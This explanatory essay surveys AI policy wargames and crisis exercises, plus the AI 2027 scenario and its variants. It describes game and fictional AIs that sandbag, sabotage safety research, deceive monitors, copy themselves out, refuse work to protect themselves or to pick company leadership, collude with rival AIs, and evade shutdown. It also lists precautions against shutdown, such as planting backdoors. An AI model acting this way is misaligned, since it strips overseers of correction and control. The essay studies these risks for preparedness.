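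Even so, the exercise probably makes persuasion look easier than it would be. The person playing the AI has only human powers of persuasion, so to depict a more persuasive AI, someone has to rule that its advice succeeds. One or two people also play the whole American government, so persuading them is enough to change what the country does, whereas a real president has a cabinet, courts, a party and officials who are slow to carry out orders. Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as they are in the game, but he still thinks it very possible that future AIs will follow their specifications and be highly persuasive. He suggests that developers should err towards AIs that stay open to correction and avoid undue influence on their users.

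### AIs that refused to build their successors

Because a person plays the AI, it can do things that none of the participants planned for. Several examples come from a discussion under the essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and all of them declined to improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence because they didn't think they could control what they built. Their makers had kept building AI despite having the same problem.

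The essay argues that real AIs would have good reason to refuse to help build their successors. A company that uses a model to build a better one will then discard the old one, so an AI that cares about its own survival gains nothing by helping. Others in the discussion were less convinced. An AI might reason, as companies do, that if it refuses, a competitor's AI will go ahead anyway. Its developers could try to train the refusals out of it. Training would also favour AIs that hold convenient beliefs, such as that current methods will work on their successors. And if controlling a successor is only slightly too hard for humans, a slightly smarter machine might solve the problem and see no reason to wait. One reply was that humans race partly because they disagree about the danger, and that AIs which think more clearly would settle the question sooner.

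The AI players in that game had to guess how hard it is to control a successor, and their guess decided whether superintelligence arrived. The humans were lucky to get a pause, but it didn't give them control. Their AIs were still misaligned and had privately concluded that waiting was the better option.

Another participant had heard about a game in which the Western AI was aligned but only its player knew. Whenever the Western players tried to find out what the AI could do, its player announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The others were horrified and assumed that it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player said something like "I was ensuring a smooth transition to a post-AGI world". The story is second-hand but plausible. People can't tell from the outside whether an AI is holding back to protect them or to protect itself, so they may shut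 down an aligned one by mistake.

In a third game, the Trump administration had taken over the American AI company. Its AI refused to do further capabilities work until people it trusted were in charge, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. The AI apparently cared about human flourishing, as its specification required, and it was using its position to choose who ran the company. If the humans had given in, they would have had a well-meaning AI that they could no longer overrule. One player doubted that the game was realistic because it started from an optimistic mix of values, in which the AI's main fault was a short-sighted habit of gaming its training rewards.

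### Playing something cleverer than yourself

Playing a superintelligence is hard for a human. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than what a real one could come up with, and Mowshowitz thought the AIs looked like the most challenging role. The time limit adds to the difficulty, because a 30-minute turn in the current version stands for one to three months. The player has half an hour to plan what many copies of a fast-thinking system could work on for that whole period.

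The exercise avoids part of this problem by fixing the AI's abilities in advance. The player doesn't have to invent a brilliant way of breaking into a computer network, because a schedule sets how good the AI is at hacking and the facilitator works out whether the attempt succeeds. The player supplies the aims and the general plan. But the result then depends heavily on the schedule. Mowshowitz found that it mattered a lot when certain abilities appeared, above all superhuman persuasion. A reader of his account liked the idea of also rolling dice for when abilities appear, which would at least stop every game from repeating the same forecast.

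The facilitator's judgement is the other weak point. In 2026 about 40 people in Berkeley tested The Endgame, a larger game by D. Scott Phoenix that has no explicit limits on what a team can do in a turn. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's review of the test, had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise and found the formats fairly similar. The commenter wished both would respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that quick decisions from a busy game master limited the games. This especially affects clever moves by the AI player, because a facilitator who doesn't see how a move could work will probably rule that it fails.

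Some designers have several people play the AI. Three people did so in The Endgame, though the players disagreed about whether this team represented an independent superintelligence or a group of humans misusing powerful models, so they couldn't have said whom they were losing control to. One reader of the review suggested giving the role to an online crowd that could discuss its moves faster than the people in the room. Others want language models to play the AIs. In 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announced a role-playing game that reverses the usual arrangement, with all the players together playing one misaligned AI and the game master playing the humans who try to stop it. Several people scheming for a whole session will think of more moves than one person can in half an hour. But the humans' defences are only as good as one game master can make them, and the game's makers designed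 it above all to be fun.

The Endgame's reviewer proposed a different remedy for a future version. The AI players would mostly watch at first, then gain new powers as companies released better models, without the other teams knowing how powerful they had become. By the top level, the AI would be practically unstoppable unless the whole world united against it, and perhaps even then. This design captures the fear that a dangerous AI could stay unnoticed until it is too late. Because it makes a late human victory nearly impossible, the game could show whether people act in time but not whether acting late would work.

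These choices push the results in different directions. Generous rulings on persuasion and a steep schedule help the AI, while an unimaginative player helps the humans. Having a person visibly play the AI also helps the humans, because it reminds them that the AI may be hiding something, a reminder people don't get when they use a helpful product at work.

The players' limited imagination can also affect the written scenarios. In one ending of AI 2027, a company discovers that its best AI is misaligned and shuts it down. A reader asked why such a capable system hadn't taken precautions beforehand, and suggested several. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far and offered possible answers, for instance that the AI might be excellent at research but weaker at office politics, or that some of the precautions would have been risky for it. The author also mentioned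 that nobody had taken these precautions in the wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Their absence from the games is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

The exercise and the scenario can't independently confirm each other, because more than a dozen of the exercises informed AI 2027, and AI 2027 now sets the pace of the exercise. The project also thanks Adler and Mowshowitz, among others, for reviewing the scenario's text. The obvious check is to put people with other backgrounds in the human roles. Mowshowitz had heard that one game, whose players had something like a national security background, was rather hopeful in key ways. He wanted to see whether the result would hold up when more people with that background played.

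## Crisis exercises for officials, where control is already slipping

Mowshowitz wanted to know how people with a national security background would fare against an AI. RAND runs exercises for such people, but the games end before anyone finds out whether the humans won. Its "Day After AGI" exercises also start later in the story than the AI Futures Project's game. The players have two hours to advise the American president on a crisis that has already begun.

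### How the exercises work

Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions. They then discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the facilitator moves the story forward, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. Players don't have to imitate the real officials. Someone playing the Secretary of State, for example, should just look after the State Department's interests.

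The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't mention stays as it is today, including the weaknesses in computer networks. Players therefore can't assume that Congress has passed an AI law or that somebody has installed an off switch, and if they want either, they have to notice that it is missing.

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, one of the researchers behind them. Girven puts total playing time at more than 1,400 hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players per session. RAND later drew on 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, for *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, and on 17 for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. Some games may appear in both reports, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

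RAND's exercises start in the middle of a crisis because Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think US policy on AGI will probably develop in response to particular incidents, not mainly in advance. As they explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, the effects of AGI could be very large, but nobody knows what form they will take. Officials can still prepare for such incidents, as they do for other emergencies, and the exercises are meant to show what they would need. RAND kept the sessions short and free of homework so that it could repeat them with many kinds of people.

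### An attack that nobody can explain

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Their table lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials made up the entire fourth group, while the third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The researchers also slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs.

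The story opens in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players can consider military action against suspected countries, or shutting down digital systems in case AI agents are involved.

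A week later in the story, the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have started acting on their own, for example by taking over factories. They are damaging economies and armed forces. No human controls them, they don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In Stix and colleagues' terms, this is at least bounded loss of control. Whether it becomes strict loss depends on what happens after the second turn, when the exercise ends. The participants have no control over the agents in either turn, but they can be sure of that only in the second.

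### Why the culprit mattered so much

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States would have to respond forcefully and prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI was acting on its own, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players saw that these responses were incompatible, since a government can hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security.

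Suppose the advisers think there is a 60% chance that China did it and a 40% chance that it was a rogue AI. If they respond as if China did it and they are wrong, they will discover a week later that they urgently need help from a government they have just threatened. They could also wrongly blame a rogue AI, in which case they would have offered cooperation to an attacker and lost time to prepare for war. More certainty would help, but even a fairly well-informed guess leaves a serious risk of making the AI problem harder to solve.

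The players also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which pushed them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that would themselves cause disruption. They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

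Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. This answer from players is to be expected, since the designers withheld the culprit's identity and asked them directly about attribution. The players' reasoning about China is more informative, because it shows how the United States could lose the partner it would need to regain control if it misidentified the attacker.

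*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* (2026) describes RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, in which players faced a similar puzzle. American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As those weaknesses are fixed, the United States starts losing its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't rule out an AI that has escaped its operators or a third party exploiting the confusion.

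Across six sessions, many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access before they lost it. Some suggested stealing the model. But if LING MAO really had escaped, its Chinese operators would probably know best how to stop it, and American sabotage would give them a reason not to share what they knew.

Slow attribution was a problem again in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits anger over AI in the United States. But RAND's designers wrote the ambiguity into all three scenarios. We can infer from the repetition that they consider attribution important and that players struggle with it when they have little evidence, but not how much evidence a real government would have.

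### What the players wished they had

In all four sessions of Robot Insurgency, the players tried to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure, and realised the government had little ability to do either. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They fell back on the official categories of critical infrastructure as a first list of what to protect, but these weren't detailed enough for deciding what to unplug.

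Players also saw that private companies, including foreign ones, would have to do much of the work, since many of the robots might be imports. The president could order a shutdown, but manufacturers and network owners would have to carry it out, and the government depended on them even to learn what the AI was doing. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. In two sessions, players considering in hindsight what the country could have prepared raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every networked car would also appeal to a hacker, or to a government that wanted to keep people at home.

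All four groups wanted to counterattack once they knew AI agents were responsible, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They expected much of the country's infrastructure to be too badly compromised to recover easily, so they also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. One group doubted it could trust ordinary communications.

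Players in every session wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up well before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting American weakness in the meantime. These requests are compatible if both sides have already used the channel, but much harder to combine if the first call comes during an attack, from a government whose forces are on alert.

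Other requests concerned the AI itself. The players wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly, which would probably require help from AI companies because most of the relevant experts work there. They wanted to know what motivated the agents and whether they could talk to them. In every session, some players also argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and wanted plans to keep developing it during the emergency. They may be right, but this would mean responding to AI systems that nobody controls by rushing out new ones and trusting them to obey.

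In two groups, players disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying robots and other potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

### What nobody gets to play

The AI agents in Robot Insurgency escape before the game begins. Players don't see who built them, what warnings people missed or which decision let them out, so the game can't show how control passes from humans to AI. In some of its exercises, RAND asks players to consider what could have prevented the crisis. But they discuss this with hindsight, which doesn't test whether anyone would have acted at the time, when there was a product to release and no one had yet died in Los Angeles.

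Nobody plays the AI either. RAND writes both turns in advance, and the agents spread regardless of what the players recommend in the first turn. The agents never react to a shutdown, hide from a search or offer Washington a deal against Beijing, as a determined player in the AI role might in the AI Futures Project's game. By the usual definitions, Robot Insurgency is therefore a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame.

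The session then ends with advice to the president. There is no third turn in which a facilitator decides whether the advice worked, so groups don't find out whether isolating one data centre or using electromagnetic weapons would have succeeded. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread as far as the briefing described, but no group could test that view.

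These omissions have advantages. A fixed story gives every group the same crisis, which is also why Millot and colleagues did not use a live opponent in the 1990s. It keeps the exercise short enough for busy people, too. The format works reasonably well for listing things to prepare, but finding out which of them would help takes further work.

Smith and colleagues plan to vary the exercise in future runs. They may let players trace the attack quickly, better protect the infrastructure in the story, or give players a finished response plan to criticise. If they run enough sessions with and without quick tracing, they could learn whether it changes what players recommend. To learn whether the recommendations would restore control, they would also need rules for how the agents respond.

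The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, started its April 2025 exercise in Washington at an earlier point in the crisis. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants first had to work out from ambiguous intelligence whether there had been a loss of control at an AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference, followed by hints that China might have developed AGI. Some participants played China, but nobody played the AI. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered them all.

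### Crises in which the AI still obeys

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, humans are in control at the start and, as far as anyone knows, still in control at the end. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed what it considers the threshold for AGI, and asks the government for support. By then the most powerful known system belongs to a private company, and the players have no reliable way to check what it can do.

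The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and some saw a case for giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Officials who skip the usual checks to help a company they can't evaluate give up some of their ability to correct its course, even though no AI system in this scenario seizes control.

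RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 other games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Participants repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a crisis in which criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model with public funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers also had to deal with the company behind the model, which their own government had helped to build.

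At the start, the developer can still restrict access to FlowGPT, and the government can put pressure on the developer. But using that power would force ministers to admit that they had backed a dangerous product, and it would damage a company they regard as a strategic asset. They also have to rely on the developer's own assessment of the risks, because they have no trustworthy way to test the model themselves. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, and they wanted to agree in advance on thresholds for deciding this, which Somani and colleagues describe as missing.

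In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are open, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The government loses the leverage it had in the first turn, because pressuring FlowGPT's developer doesn't affect the new model. By the end, no company or state can withdraw the capability.

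This loss of control is unusual because every copy of the model still obeys whoever runs it. Even so, the ministers have less power to stop the attacks than leaders dealing with one misbehaving model on one company's servers. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials turned instead to measures that don't depend on the developer, such as protecting vulnerable infrastructure and working with allies. Those measures limit the damage but leave the copies in circulation.

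### Starting from the question of who is in control

A one-day Canadian exercise made control part of its design. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Groups discussed descriptions of the world in 2030 and what each would mean for national security, rather than playing in turns.

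*AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), by the organisers Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five possible levels of AI progress, two levels of controllability (high or low) and three possible numbers of frontier developers (many, two or one). The organisers selected five scenarios from the 30 resulting combinations.

| Scenario for 2030 | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|
| AI Stall | Many companies and their users, with systems only slightly better than in 2026 |
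| Precarious Precipice | Mostly its users, though people are handing over more and more decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or governments, each with an obedient superintelligence |
| Hyperpower | One company or government, or a faction within it |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody |

Each scenario fixes who is in control throughout the exercise, so control changed only when participants imagined what would come next. The group that discussed an American Hyperpower expected the chief executive of one company to have the final say over the superintelligence. It suggested several ways the executive might lose that power, including nationalisation, a military coup and a nuclear strike by a rival that feared falling too far behind. The group also considered that the United States might agree with its adversary to destroy the system, but only pretend to do so and carry on in secret.

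The group that discussed a Chinese Hyperpower identified no benefits, and some of its members thought that it would mean the end of the world. They regarded the United States as an ally with similar values, so an American superintelligence worried them less. When somebody asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that Canada should hope to be on good terms with the United States when the time came. The players in RAND's American games can at least imagine directing the country that leads in AI, but for most other governments, human control of a superintelligence would probably mean control by foreigners.

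In the closing discussion, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. Under the rules of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, more deployments add risk, because each one requires another safety roll. But in Hypercompetition and Hyperpower the AI obeys by definition, so the remaining danger is what its owners will do, and several owners may restrain one another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unlikely that humans could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included an obedient one because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

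The Rogue ASI group had the hardest task. Its members expected events to move much faster than governments could decide. Like RAND's players, they considered electromagnetic pulses, though on a global scale, but acknowledged that destroying the world's electronics would cause mass starvation. They also suggested negotiating with the AI, keeping critical networks offline and training citizen defence brigades. Above all, they wanted international agreements to stop anyone from creating such a system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota share that priority because they think it is most likely too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it can outthink humanity.

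RAND's researchers plan for the aftermath because they doubt that governments will do enough beforehand, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota put prevention first because they doubt that much could be done afterwards in the worst case. Both could be right. The agents in Robot Insurgency are dangerous mainly because they have spread so widely, and backups and targeted shutdowns might defeat them. The same preparations might only delay an AI far cleverer than its opponents. They could still be worth having for other disasters, and one participant in Ottawa compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with baby carriages.

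## Scenarios in which control is lost suddenly

A written scenario can follow each decision that leads up to a crisis such as RAND's Robot Insurgency. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI goes from an unreliable assistant to a superintelligence between mid-2025 and the end of 2027.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Drafts were continued to an ending, then discarded and started again, many times. This process produced the race ending, in which almost everyone is killed. A more hopeful slowdown ending was added afterward. The two endings diverge in October 2027, when a ten-member committee decides whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in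 the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the decision.

### How OpenBrain loses track of its AI

OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By January 2027, its newest model, Agent-2, triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it could probably survive on its own by hacking into servers and copying itself, though nobody knows whether it would try to escape.

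Agent-2 would still be easy to stop, but few people know what it can do. In notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the number at about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials, besides some Chinese spies. Only ten of the employees work on alignment. Only the White House could step in from outside, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. In February, China steals Agent-2, after which no American can switch off every copy. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain but settles for tighter security.

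Agent-3 follows in March, with a change that makes it both more capable and harder to supervise. Earlier models reason in words, which researchers can read. Agent-3 instead feeds long lists of numbers back into itself. A word fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), roughly as much as one of those numbers, and each list contains thousands. *AI 2027* estimates that this "neuralese" could carry over 1,000 times more information than text. To find out what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a summary or try to decipher the numbers with limited tools.

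They also can't keep up with Agent-3's work. People need several days to check what it does in one, so they rely on Agent-2 to help. During training they catch Agent-3 lying less and less often, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. By June, removing every human researcher would slow the work by only half.

Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and puts them in charge of its cybersecurity. Agent-3 is supposed to monitor them, but it understands Agent-4's reasoning no better than people understand Agent-3's. The executives can still order a shutdown, and in August the company and officials agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. But the people with the authority to order a shutdown can no longer tell whether one is needed.

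### The evidence and the vote

Agent-4 knows it is misaligned. The system wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to it. It therefore deliberately underperforms on the small part of safety research that might reveal its misalignment.

Two results cast suspicion on Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Detectors trained to recognise internal activity linked to bad behaviour also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. But the detectors give false alarms, and each result could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and use it to design something more trustworthy.

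A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 point out that the evidence against it is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes extra training and closer monitoring at almost full speed. Waiting for better evidence while Agent-4 keeps working wouldn't help the committee much, because Agent-4 does most of the research that could produce that evidence.

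### If the committee continues

In the race ending of "AI 2027", the fictional company OpenBrain makes quick fixes to its AI system Agent-4, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which the company starts using in November. Agent-5 reads the company's messages, works out what evidence would make the oversight committee stop, and makes sure none appears. Its monitors are older models, one of which cooperates with it.

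By December, cabinet members and generals spend hours a day talking to Agent-5. It could perhaps seize power immediately, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps making itself useful. The narrator says this was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. By mid-2028 Agent-5 runs all of OpenBrain's computers, and officials almost always accept its recommendations.

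The American and Chinese AIs then persuade their governments to build robot armies against each other. In 2029 they negotiate a peace, under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Their leaders think it will serve both nations, but it is a compromise between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Humans lose control about two and a half years before they find out. During that time, diseases and poverty disappear, and most people believe that researchers have solved alignment. Judged by economic damage, as in Stix and colleagues' scheme, these years would look like the most successful in history until the last few months.

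Kokotajlo and colleagues say their scenario would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the committee already wanted to believe that things were fine.

### If the committee slows down

In the other ending, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, which forces them to message each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside specialists, who take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions. The copies' contradictory answers show that Agent-4 has been hiding research that humans could have used to understand it, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

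The company returns to Agent-3 and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see any plot in its reasoning. The company studies what went wrong and has an aligned model, Safer-2, by January 2028. Three months later its descendant Safer-4 is superintelligent, and the humans are again unable to oversee it well. Safer-4 passes its tests, but AIs wrote most of them, and if they missed something, nobody will know until it is too late.

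| Date in the story | Who could still stop the leading AI | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain's executives or the president | Agent-2 could survive an escape |
| September 2027 | The same people, though Agent-4 runs the company's security | There are warning signs but no proof |
| October 2027 | The joint committee | The same, and now the public knows too |
| December 2027, race | Probably the American government | It believes that Agent-5 is loyal |
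| Mid-2028, race | Nobody, in practice | Most people think the AI is safe |
| December 2027, slowdown | The committee | Safer-1 is misaligned, but they can read its thoughts |
| April 2028, slowdown | The committee, provided that Safer-4 is aligned | The tests look good, but people can't check them properly |

The slowdown ending also concentrates power. To stay ahead of China, the president makes five rival companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The committee now consists of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the president. They can read one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot against the rest. Kokotajlo told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. In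 this ending those minds obey the committee. The story leaves open whether the committee eventually shares its power with Congress or keeps it for good.

Even the committee gives up some control. In July 2028, China's misaligned AI secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to divide outer space. The two AIs design their own Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and it will uphold the agreement despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while China's leaders hear only about a peace treaty. By the strict definition, both countries lose control because they can no longer correct this AI, though the Americans know what they are agreeing to.

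### What the story needs to be true

Each ending depends on assumptions that a reader could reasonably reject. Both assume that AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything within 2027. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this could happen about five times slower or faster, so it might take five years or only ten weeks. The story also depends on neuralese, or a similar form of reasoning that people can't easily read. If the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would be more optimistic. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about what goals such systems would have.

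The lead over China's DeepCent is also only two months, so even a short pause looks like conceding the race. If DeepCent had been two years behind, the committee could have investigated Agent-4 for a year and still been ahead.

For the slowdown ending to happen, Agent-4 must also accept its shutdown, researchers must find a reliable way to align AI within about three months, and the powerful people on the committee must not seize control when they have the chance.

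We shouldn't expect all these details to come true together, even if each one is a good guess. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Its main conclusion could still be much more likely, since there may be many other routes to losing control. But even a reader who accepts the basic mechanism should be sceptical about the dates.

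### What the wargames contributed

According to *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed its story. In the later chapters, the authors had to guess the strategy of AI more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Running the exercises made them specify what each party would try, instead of writing only that the AI would find some way to win, and gave them a better sense of the situation.

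Using the games to decide what a real AI would do is harder to justify. The reader who doubted that Agent-4 would accept its shutdown also wondered how OpenBrain could have prepared to lock the shared memory without alerting the AI that ran its cybersecurity. This reader suggested precautions Agent-4 could have taken, including planting a hidden way back into the company's network, letting a competitor steal a copy of it and leaking embarrassing facts about its opponents on the committee. Players had taken none of these precautions in the wargames.

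How much we can infer from a good strategy's absence from the games depends on how often players would think of it. If planting a way back in is an excellent move, but a busy player thinks of it in only one game in 50, there is a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) that it never comes up in 25 games. If players would think of it in one game in five, that chance falls below 1%, and the move's absence would suggest that they had considered and rejected it. But probably only some of the games reached a point where humans had caught the AI and were about to shut it down. If only five did, the chance in the one-in-five case rises to 33%. The games also shared an organiser and a starting point, so they weren't independent.

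Finding a strategy in an exercise is better evidence than failing to find one. If a person can think of it in half an hour, a superintelligence can too, so the story should address it. The exercises are therefore useful for finding dangers but can't rule any out.

Kokotajlo has also used the games to judge how likely an outcome is. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of competing AIs, months of geopolitical upheaval are followed by a grand treaty. Kokotajlo found this a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the games. The games seem like weak evidence for this, because in a four-hour game the negotiators sit in the same room, no parliament has to ratify what they sign, and everyone wants the story to end. Counting outcomes by type of player would help a little, for instance by showing whether diplomats agree on treaties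 less often than AI researchers do. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, has encouraged Kokotajlo to compile such statistics.

### Three companies one month apart

In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 uses one of the strategies that the players had missed. It foresees that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are also only a month behind OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project describes these as the two main changes from AI 2027, and it kept the dates the same to make the effects of the changes clearer. But it also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and the AIs more manipulative, so we can't attribute every difference to competition.

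Competition pushes the companies to sell powerful models sooner, so the public sees the danger sooner. A NeuroMorph model updates a hospital's software and removes a safety check to speed it up, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. Congress requires companies to hand over their models for testing, and NeuroMorph puts more of its computing power into safety. Having more companies also raises the chance that one of them gets alignment right, which Elaris does with a model called Elara-3.

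Agent-4 agrees to work with the AI of DeepCent, a Chinese company. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned and already runs most of the company's research. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other, but Agent-4 has edited its own records and tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious, so the human experts can't be sure which to believe. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

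In AI 2027 a shutdown ended the danger from Agent-4, but here it removes only the copies at OpenBrain. DeepCent later freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent others to computers around the world. In November it publishes itself across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments as protection against American domination. Over a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, start to use it. Each government can switch off its own copies, but that would leave it weaker than its neighbours, and the other copies would keep running. A complete shutdown would now require an agreement between governments that Agent-4 is advising.

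Agent-4 can't take over the world alone either. It and its ally, a Chinese AI, put their chances at 10% and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because America has far more computing power. They try to provoke a world war. When Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, Elara-3 persuades Washington to respond with restraint, and the three AIs start to bargain. The Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs agree to leave Earth alone.

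The governments sign a public treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. Factories then produce chips that can run only Consensus-1, which enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space. Only the AIs and top American officials know about the division. People survive and prosper, but they cannot get back the three-quarters of space they lost.

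Having several AIs isn't enough to protect people in the scenario. In the race ending, two misaligned AIs also make a bargain, and humans get nothing because neither AI represents them. Humans get a share here because Elara-3 is honest, reports the offer to the White House and has America's computing power behind it. If Elaris had also failed at alignment, the same negotiations could have left humans with nothing.

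The scenario's author thinks that even with Elara-3, the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. He also tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, but ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the problems reflect something real about the situation or only his own lack of imagination.

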